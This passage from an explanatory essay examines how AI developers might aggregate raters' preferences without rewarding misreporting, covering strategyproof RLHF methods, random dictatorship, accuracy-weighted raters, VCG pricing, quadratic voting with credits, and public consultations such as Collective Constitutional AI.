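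Raters usually compare responses instead of naming a point on a scale, so a developer has to infer raters' preferences from their choices. Buening and colleagues describe each response by a list of features, such as its clarity. Each rater gives every feature a weight, and a response's value to that rater is the weighted sum of its features. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a rater chooses one response over another. A strategic rater answers as if their weights were different, to get a model that is better for them.

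The proof that existing training methods are vulnerable uses a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose ten raters, none of whom care about emojis, judge two styles of response. Style A has one unit of clarity and no emojis, and style B has no clarity and 20 emojis. Nine raters value a unit of clarity at 1. The tenth prefers vague answers and values it at −1. If everyone is honest, A is worth 9 − 1 = 8 in total and B is worth 0.

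The tenth rater can answer as if he cared only about emojis and valued each at 1. A then appears to be worth 9 and B 20, so the company trains the model to use style B, and the other raters lose everything they would have gained. Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under one recent method for combining diverse preferences. Another method, which tries to help the worst-off rater, can also be manipulated.

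Making a method strategyproof can reduce the total value raters get from the result. Suppose each of the ten raters has a favourite style that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while an eleventh style is worth 0.99 to each of them, or 9.9 in total. If one rater's favourite always wins, the total is 1, and choosing that rater at random doesn't help. Buening and colleagues used Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem to prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case, however much data it has.

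They avoid this limit by assuming that the model can achieve any combination of average feature values within fixed ranges. Their method, the pessimistic median, then has three steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own answers, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature. Because of the margins of error, this gives a range of possible medians.
3. Choose the model that does best if the true medians are the least favourable ones in that range.

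In the emoji example, nine raters give emojis a weight of zero, so the median is zero whatever the tenth rater claims. Since the model can adjust each feature separately, raters can't gain on one feature by misreporting their preference on another. But if more detail always meant longer answers, for example, a rater who wanted detail could gain by hiding a dislike of length.

The pessimistic median is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in estimating the weights can shift the medians. If each rater makes n comparisons and there are d features, the most a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve it. The limit also depends on how well the comparisons cover all the models that a lie could produce, so data about the best model alone isn't enough.

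If raters are honest, the average loss compared with the best possible model is at most about

√(d/k) + k·√(d/n),

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the data covers the best model. The first part shrinks as more raters take part, because in this model the median of many raters' weights comes close to the mean. That needn't happen if a minority cares far more than everyone else, as the students who need Pell Grants might. The second part grows with the number of raters. To keep it constant with ten times as many raters, each of them would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons.

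Buening and colleagues support the method with proofs, which leaves open how real raters would respond to it. They also assume that the features are known in advance and that a rater's weights fully describe what the rater wants.

### Voting on each question separately

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use the same kind of weights but leave aside how to estimate them. They consider a model that chooses between two responses to each of many questions. They summarise the model by its impact, which is how much more of each feature its choices deliver than coin tosses would. For example, if one response always has one more unit of detail than the other and the model picks it 90 percent of the time, the impact on detail is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Somebody who values a unit of detail at 2 then gains 0.8.

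The menu principle also applies directly here, with possible impacts as the items on each person's menu. But the principle doesn't provide a way to construct such menus, and finding every strategyproof method is a long-standing open problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore study some simpler rules.

One family of rules turns each person's reported weights into a vote on every question, and the votes determine how often the model gives each response. An extra vote must never make a response less likely, and a unanimous vote must always win. Honesty is best because a vote on one question doesn't affect the others, so a false vote can only make that answer worse for the voter. Exaggerating doesn't help, since a vote records only which response a person prefers. In the emoji example, style A would win a majority vote by nine to one.

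The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to these rules because each question has only two possible answers, and people's preferences on one question don't depend on the answers to the others.

Another option is random dictatorship, in which the model answers each question as a randomly chosen participant would. If 70 percent of people prefer a response, the model gives it 70 percent of the time. A developer wouldn't have to train a separate model for each participant. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model can give each participant the same average benefit as the random draw would, or come as close to it as the developer likes.

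Random dictatorship can be bad for minorities with strong preferences. Suppose one person in ten values response A at 10 more than response B, while each of the others values B at 1 more than A. Response A is better by 1 in total, but the model gives B 90 percent of the time, so a coin toss would do better. In the worst case, the rule can deliver an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total benefit.

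### Is ordinary training already a vote?

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary RLHF comes close to voting on each question. If raters always pick the response they prefer, and the training questions match the ones the model will face, RLHF is strategyproof in their framework.

In the Borda example, two of response A's supporters gained by falsely picking C over B because only the top-scoring response mattered. Here, the model keeps having to choose between the responses in every pair, and it picks each response about as often as its score implies. People who falsely vote for C over B will therefore see C instead of B more often, and they lose more from this than they gain from helping A. How closely a real system resembles either case depends on how strongly its training favours the highest-scoring responses.

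Raters again have a reason to misreport if honest raters are inconsistent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater whose favourite response leads by one point picks it 73 percent of the time. If she answers as if it led by three points, she picks it 95 percent of the time. With ten equally weighted raters and a single kind of question, this makes the model about 2 percentage points more likely to give her favourite response. She can always gain a little more by exaggerating further. A company that checks for carelessness by repeating questions wouldn't catch her, because exaggerating makes her answers more consistent.

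Wojtowicz and colleagues applied several rules to choices that people had made in four earlier studies. They estimated each person's weights from that person's choices and calculated how much each rule would benefit them. As a check, they also measured how well such weights predicted choices they hadn't used for the estimate:

| What people chose between | Average comparisons per person | Choices predicted correctly |
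|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 480 | 87.8% |
| Recipients of donated food | 45 | 79.5% |
| Victims in a car accident | 69 | 60.1% |
| Responses from AI models | 57 | 74.5% |

Random dictatorship lost only a "limited fraction" of the best possible benefit in these datasets, and it lost less where people agreed more. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly agreed on which features were good but differed in how much they cared about them. In the accident and AI response datasets, they also disagreed about which features were good. None of the datasets contained the extreme conflicts that produce the worst case.

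The accident results are the least reliable, because the estimated weights predicted choices only a little better than a coin toss. More complicated preferences don't seem to be the main cause. Allowing a feature's value to rise or fall at a changing rate clearly improved predictions only for kidneys. Even if people's preferences did work this way, ignoring that would lose at most 4 percent of the benefit in any of the four datasets.

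The data on AI responses came from 2,387 people, who each made few comparisons. With so many people and so little data from each, the pessimistic median's guaranteed limit on lost benefit would be too loose to be useful, although the method might do better than that limit.

Ordinary RLHF, random dictatorship and the model with the highest total benefit would each have left some people in that dataset worse off than coin tosses. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to set a minimum benefit for everyone by giving extra weight to those who would otherwise be harmed. This lowers the average benefit, mostly because of a small number of people. It could also reward people for exaggerating how badly a model would hurt them, and the proofs of strategyproofness don't cover this weighting.

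None of these calculations tests whether people would be honest under the rules, because the participants had answered ordinary survey questions and their answers didn't determine how any of the new models would behave.

### Giving accurate raters more weight

A company that hears from the same raters repeatedly can use their record to decide how much to trust them. In 2024, Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan proposed combining raters' reports in a weighted average and adjusting the weights to reward honesty. Buening and colleagues object that this treats raters as trying to influence the company's estimate of preferences, when raters care instead about how the finished model behaves.

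Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, develop the approach for questions that have a correct answer. For example, a navigation company could ask drivers for the probability that a road is congested, and use the weighted average of their answers to train a model that describes traffic. Sensors in the road later show whether it was congested. The company then updates each driver's weight:

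new weight = old weight × (1 − α × squared error),

where α is a small positive number. If a driver answers several questions in a round, the company uses the average squared error.

This is the quadratic scoring rule with influence in place of money, so a driver expects to keep the most weight by reporting the probability she believes. Everyone's weight falls over time, but the most accurate raters lose the least, so their share of the total rises.

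A popular alternative, Hedge, multiplies the weight by e^(−η × squared error), where η sets the step size. This gives raters a reason to exaggerate. With η equal to 1, a driver who believes 80 percent does best by saying about 90 percent. The incentive to exaggerate is much weaker with the small steps that suit a long series of rounds. With five raters, 500 rounds and the step size Hao and Duan recommend for their own method, her best answer under Hedge would be about 80.5 percent.

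Hao and Duan compare the weighted average with always listening to whichever rater turns out to be best. With N raters and T rounds, the weighted average's squared error is larger by at most

3·√(ln N / (2T))

per round. For five raters and 500 rounds this is 0.12, and four times as many rounds would halve it. Taking the median doesn't offer the same guarantee, because it ignores how accurate each rater has been.

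In a simulation with five raters, the most accurate one had over 90 percent of the influence after 500 rounds. When the company could hear from only one rater per round, that rater had nearly 80 percent after 2,500 rounds. If the sensors used to check the truth are wrong up to 5 percent of the time, a rater's best answer is still within 5 percentage points of what they believe.

The proof that honesty is the best choice assumes that raters want to maximize their expected total weight over all rounds. It doesn't cover raters who earn a bonus only above a certain weight, or who want weight so they can sway the results. For example, a resident who wants drivers to avoid her street could gain weight by reporting accurately for months, then falsely report a traffic jam there.

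Hao and Duan also used their method to train GPT-2, a small and old language model, to tell whether radio channels were busy. They report significant improvements over other ways of combining estimates from radio receivers. But receivers don't lie for gain, so this tests how well the method finds accurate sources, not whether it keeps people honest. The paper gives navigation services such as Waze as examples of where a company might use the method.

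The method can reward a driver for knowing whether a road is busy, but no sensor can check which of two polite replies he prefers. A company could instead compare his answers with the majority's. Hao and Duan prove that a common way of estimating raters' reliability, which works roughly like this, lets raters increase the weight given to their answers by agreeing with the majority even when they think it is wrong.

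## Should influence over AI behaviour have a price?

The voting rules that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied give people no reason to exaggerate, because the rules don't take into account how strongly people feel. Supporters of prices think this loses too much information.

*Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) argues that one person, one vote gives everyone an equal chance to influence the outcome but gives too little weight to those with the most at stake, which results in the tyranny of the majority. *Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) adds that voters can't trade influence over questions they barely care about for influence over the ones that matter to them.

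Suppose the college assistant that Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine has 100 users. Ninety would each pay a dollar not to hear about Pell Grants, and hearing about them is worth 20 dollars to each of the ten students who need them. A vote would go 90 to 10 against mentioning the grants, although mentioning them is worth 200 dollars in total to the ten students and costs the other users only 90.

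The VCG mechanism, which Sun and colleagues adapted to training, would reverse this result. One of the ninety could restore the original result by claiming that silence is worth 200 dollars to her. But she would then have to pay 111 dollars, the net loss her claim imposes on everyone else, for something worth one dollar to her.

### What a rich person's bid measures

These sums treat a dollar as equally important to everyone. Suppose Alice and Bob want an assistant to behave in different ways, and each would gain 10 units of welfare from getting their way. A dollar is worth one unit of welfare to Bob but only a quarter of a unit to Alice, who is richer. Bob therefore bids 10 dollars and Alice bids 40. Alice wins and, under the VCG mechanism, pays 10 dollars, so she loses only 2.5 units of welfare from the payment. She would win even if Bob cared three times as much as she did, because he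 would bid only 30 dollars.

Both bids are honest, so a strategyproof mechanism doesn't solve the problem. In a large group, differences in wealth may roughly cancel out if rich and poor people are equally common on both sides, but not if the sides are divided by wealth. Suppose 60 poorer users want an assistant to recommend free public services first, 40 richer users want it to recommend private ones, and each would gain one unit of welfare from winning. The poorer users would gain more in total and would win a majority vote, but they are outbid by 160 dollars to 60.

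The organiser could divide Alice's bid by four, but would need to know how much a dollar matters to each person, and people would have a reason to look poor. Another reply is that governments should reduce inequality through taxes and leave allocation to prices. That doesn't help an AI developer, which can't set taxes and may have users in many countries.

### Money that buys nothing else

When everyone gets an equal budget of artificial money, differences in wealth don't affect how much each person can spend. According to Election Law Blog, Posner and Weyl originally proposed letting people buy votes with real money, but their later book gives every voter the same number of credits. Wharton students similarly buy course places with tokens, and *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact* (Peysakhovich and Kroer, 2019) mentions roommates who use such a system to divide chores.

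Credits work only if people have several decisions to spend them on. If there is only one question, leftover credits are worthless, so everyone spends the whole budget and the result is the same as a majority vote. With ten questions, the students who need grants can spend most of their credits on the grants question and leave the assistant's tone to others.

However, credits show only how much people care about one question compared with the others on the list. Somebody who cares strongly about all ten questions gets the same number of credits as somebody who barely cares about any. Lalley and Weyl deal with this by assuming that society considers the distribution of credits fair, so the best outcome is the one worth the most credits in total. They also assume there are many questions, each minor enough that a saved credit keeps the same value.

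Whoever writes the list of questions also gains some power. A user who cares only about privacy has more influence over the privacy question if the other nine matter to everyone else.

### Why the price is the square

Under quadratic voting, a person who buys v votes on a question pays v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Let u be what winning instead of losing is worth to a voter, in credits, and let p be the amount by which each extra vote raises the chance of winning. Buying v votes then brings an average gain of

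p·u·v − v².

The voter should keep buying until a little more of a vote costs as much as it brings in. That happens when 2v = pu, or

v = pu/2.

If each vote raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, someone who values winning at 20 credits buys one vote, and someone who values it at 80 buys four. If this increase, p, is the same for everyone, each side's votes add up to p/2 times the total value its members place on winning, so the side with the higher total wins.

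Lalley and Weyl proved that only a quadratic price always has this effect. The table shows what happens under other prices when one voter faces four opponents who each value winning at 2. Only the ratio between the two sides' votes matters:

| Price of v votes | Votes are proportional to | One voter at 6 against four at 2 | One voter at 10 against four at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v^1.5 | u² | 36 to 16 | 100 to 16 |
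| v² | u | 6 to 8 | 10 to 8 |
| v³ | √u | 2.4 to 5.7 | 3.2 to 5.7 |

Winning is worth a total of 8 to the four opponents, so they should win the first contest and lose the second. Under the first price, the voter who cares most wins both contests, and under the third, the majority wins both. If the price rose even more steeply, everyone would buy about one vote, as in an ordinary election.

Quadratic voting isn't strategyproof, because the best number of votes depends on how close a voter expects the result to be.

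### Large groups and extremists

In reality, p isn't the same for everyone. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) worked out how rational voters would behave when buying votes with money on a single question with two answers. They assumed that voters know their own valuations, which are drawn independently from the same bounded distribution, and that everyone knows this distribution. They also assumed that the result shifts gradually from one answer to the other when the vote is nearly tied.

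They proved that, under these assumptions, the inefficiency approaches zero as the number of voters grows. This holds in every equilibrium where people with the same valuation buy the same number of votes.

If neither side has an advantage on average, everyone buys votes almost in proportion to their valuation. Each person buys fewer votes in a larger group, about half as many if there are 16 times as many voters.

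If the favoured side seemed certain to win, nobody would bother to buy many votes, and one determined opponent could cheaply overturn the result. In equilibrium, the favoured side therefore buys just enough votes that only the most extreme opponents would find it worthwhile to buy enough to win. The chance that the group contains such an extremist is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of voters.

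The theorem doesn't cover votes bought with credits or voters who misjudge their chances. In their 2018 article, Lalley and Weyl cite laboratory experiments in which people bought votes roughly in proportion to their valuations, with some noise. The outcomes were much closer to the best possible than under majority voting. Lalley and Weyl still advise against using quadratic voting for high-stakes political decisions before more small-scale trials.

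### Buying votes together

Ten votes cost Alice 100 credits if she buys them all herself, but only 10 credits in total if ten friends buy one each, so she has a reason to recruit them. In an online consultation, ten fake accounts would work just as well, and each would come with its own budget of credits.

Weyl (2015) estimated in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* that three to seven colluders with extreme preferences might be enough to do serious damage, even in a vote as large as a Californian referendum, if nobody else suspected them. That is hardly better than the VCG mechanism, where two are enough. Under quadratic voting, M people acting as one buy M times as many votes as they would separately, because each takes account of what the others gain.

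But each member of such a group has a reason to buy fewer votes than promised and let the others pay. Weyl, one of the method's inventors, estimated that when one side is the favourite, a group would need nearly 100 members before none of them could gain by breaking the agreement. A group that size would be harder to hide. He derived these results from approximations, without full proofs.

### Do credits show how much people care?

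Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, compared quadratic voting with ordinary rating scales in a survey of 3,551 Americans about ten policies. They randomly assigned people to one of three methods:

- rate how strongly they favoured or opposed each policy
- give the same ratings and also say how important each issue was to them personally
- spend 100 credits on votes for or against the policies, at quadratic prices

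To find out who cared about the issues, the researchers then gave people a chance to act. Everyone had entered a lottery with 40 $100 prizes and could promise part of any winnings to a group campaigning on guns or immigration. Four months later, some could also write to their senators about abortion or the minimum wage.

Quadratic votes predicted the donations significantly better than the ratings did. On the later tasks, their relationship with behaviour was at least twice as strong. Fewer people took part in those tasks, so these estimates are less certain. Adding the question about importance improved on the plain ratings by at most half, and this improvement was never statistically significant.

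Rating scales let people claim a strong opinion without giving anything up. In one survey, most people said they strongly supported gun control, including many who gave nothing to the cause. When respondents used credits to buy votes, those who cared less tended to buy fewer. However, 6 percent of people in the credit group dropped out of the survey, compared with 1 percent in the other groups.

The budget and the quadratic price both seem to matter. In preliminary results from another experiment, Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) found that votes at a constant price did no better than a rating scale, and neither did votes at a quadratic price without a budget.

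None of these experiments asked about AI behaviour, although a developer could easily copy the method by giving people 100 credits to spend on ten proposed rules. The votes in Cavaillé and colleagues' survey decided nothing, so people had little reason to vote strategically. The survey shows that credits can measure how much people care, but not that credits would still measure this if the votes set the rules.

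### Questions that prices may not suit

Some critics object to trading influence at all. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that markets respond to what people want, whatever their reasons, whereas citizens deciding something together should give each other reasons. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), Michael Sandel distinguished the worry that markets can be unfair when people are unequal from the worry that they can corrupt the thing being sold. Giving everyone equal credits largely addresses the unfairness but not the corruption. For example, if users could spend credits on whether an assistant helps people track their former partners, the victims' safety would be weighed as one preference among many.

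Defenders of prices can reply that a majority vote can also take away someone's safety. With either method, the organiser needs to set limits beforehand, and prices would then apply only to questions within those limits.

Setting the limits is difficult because many people care about how an AI system treats others. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, calls these preferences "nosy". One of its examples is not wanting other people to see instructions for building a bomb, which most people would consider a good reason to restrict an assistant. But suppose Bob would pay 8 dollars for a love story about two men, and Alice would pay 10 dollars to stop the assistant writing such stories for anyone. The VCG mechanism would block the stories because Alice's bid is higher. Her bid could reflect worry about a danger or disapproval of Bob's private life, so somebody has to decide which objections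 count before the bidding starts.

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that nosy preferences can bring personal freedom into conflict with efficiency. In his example, a prude most wants nobody to read a certain book, but would rather read it himself than let a lewd neighbour read it. The neighbour most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides only about his own reading, the neighbour reads the book, although both would prefer that the prude read it. If they could trade influence, they might agree that the prude will read it, but each would then control what the other reads.

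People may also have no preference until somebody asks for one. Many users have probably never considered how an assistant should discuss assisted dying. Cavaillé and colleagues suggest that having to choose between issues can help people realise what they care about, but the answers may then depend on which issues are on the list. They also warn that people may cut votes at random if the budget is too small. The link between votes and later donations is some evidence that the answers reflected more than the survey's format.

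Payment can weaken people's willingness to act for the common good, an effect economists call crowding out. In 1993, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste facility there, and 50.8 percent said yes. When the researchers added that residents would receive thousands of francs a year in compensation, only 24.6 percent said yes. They then offered more to those who had refused, and just one person changed their mind. Some people may have taken the money as a sign of danger, but few said so when asked.

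This suggests that many residents saw accepting the facility as a civic duty until money was involved. People consulted about AI might likewise stop asking what is good for everyone if they had to pay for influence. The Swiss survey tested only money, and credits may not have this effect because people can't spend them on anything else.

### Consultations without prices

AI developers have also consulted the public without charging for influence. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The exercise, *Collective Constitutional AI*, collected 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Participants could agree with a statement, disagree or pass. Software grouped people who voted alike, and the organisers favoured statements with support in every group. Anthropic then trained a model on principles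 based on those statements.

People couldn't exaggerate, because they could only agree or disagree, and agreeing with a statement could only help it within their group. But their votes also determined which group they were in. One person can change support by a percentage point in a group of 100, but by only about 0.1 points in a group of 900. Someone could gain influence by copying the smaller group's votes on questions they didn't care about. The project had no payments to discourage this, though few participants would have known enough to try it. Requiring support from every group also gives minorities some protection, but only if they vote alike on enough questions to form a group.

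OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has instead asked the public for feedback. In early 2025, it described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. That August, *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People largely agreed with it, and OpenAI made changes in response to some of the disagreements. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is investing in more public feedback of this kind.

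Because disagreements could lead to changes, participants who wanted a different rule had a reason to overstate their objections. But the company decided what to change, so participants couldn't know how much overstating would help. With over 1,000 people taking part, each person also had little reason to lie or to think hard about their answers.

Participants couldn't gain by overstating their objections in a binding majority vote on each rule, but the ten students who need grants would still lose. Credits would give them a better chance. If the credit votes were binding, though, the developer would have to guard against fake accounts and groups buying votes together. It could start by using credits in an advisory survey, which is how researchers have tested them so far.
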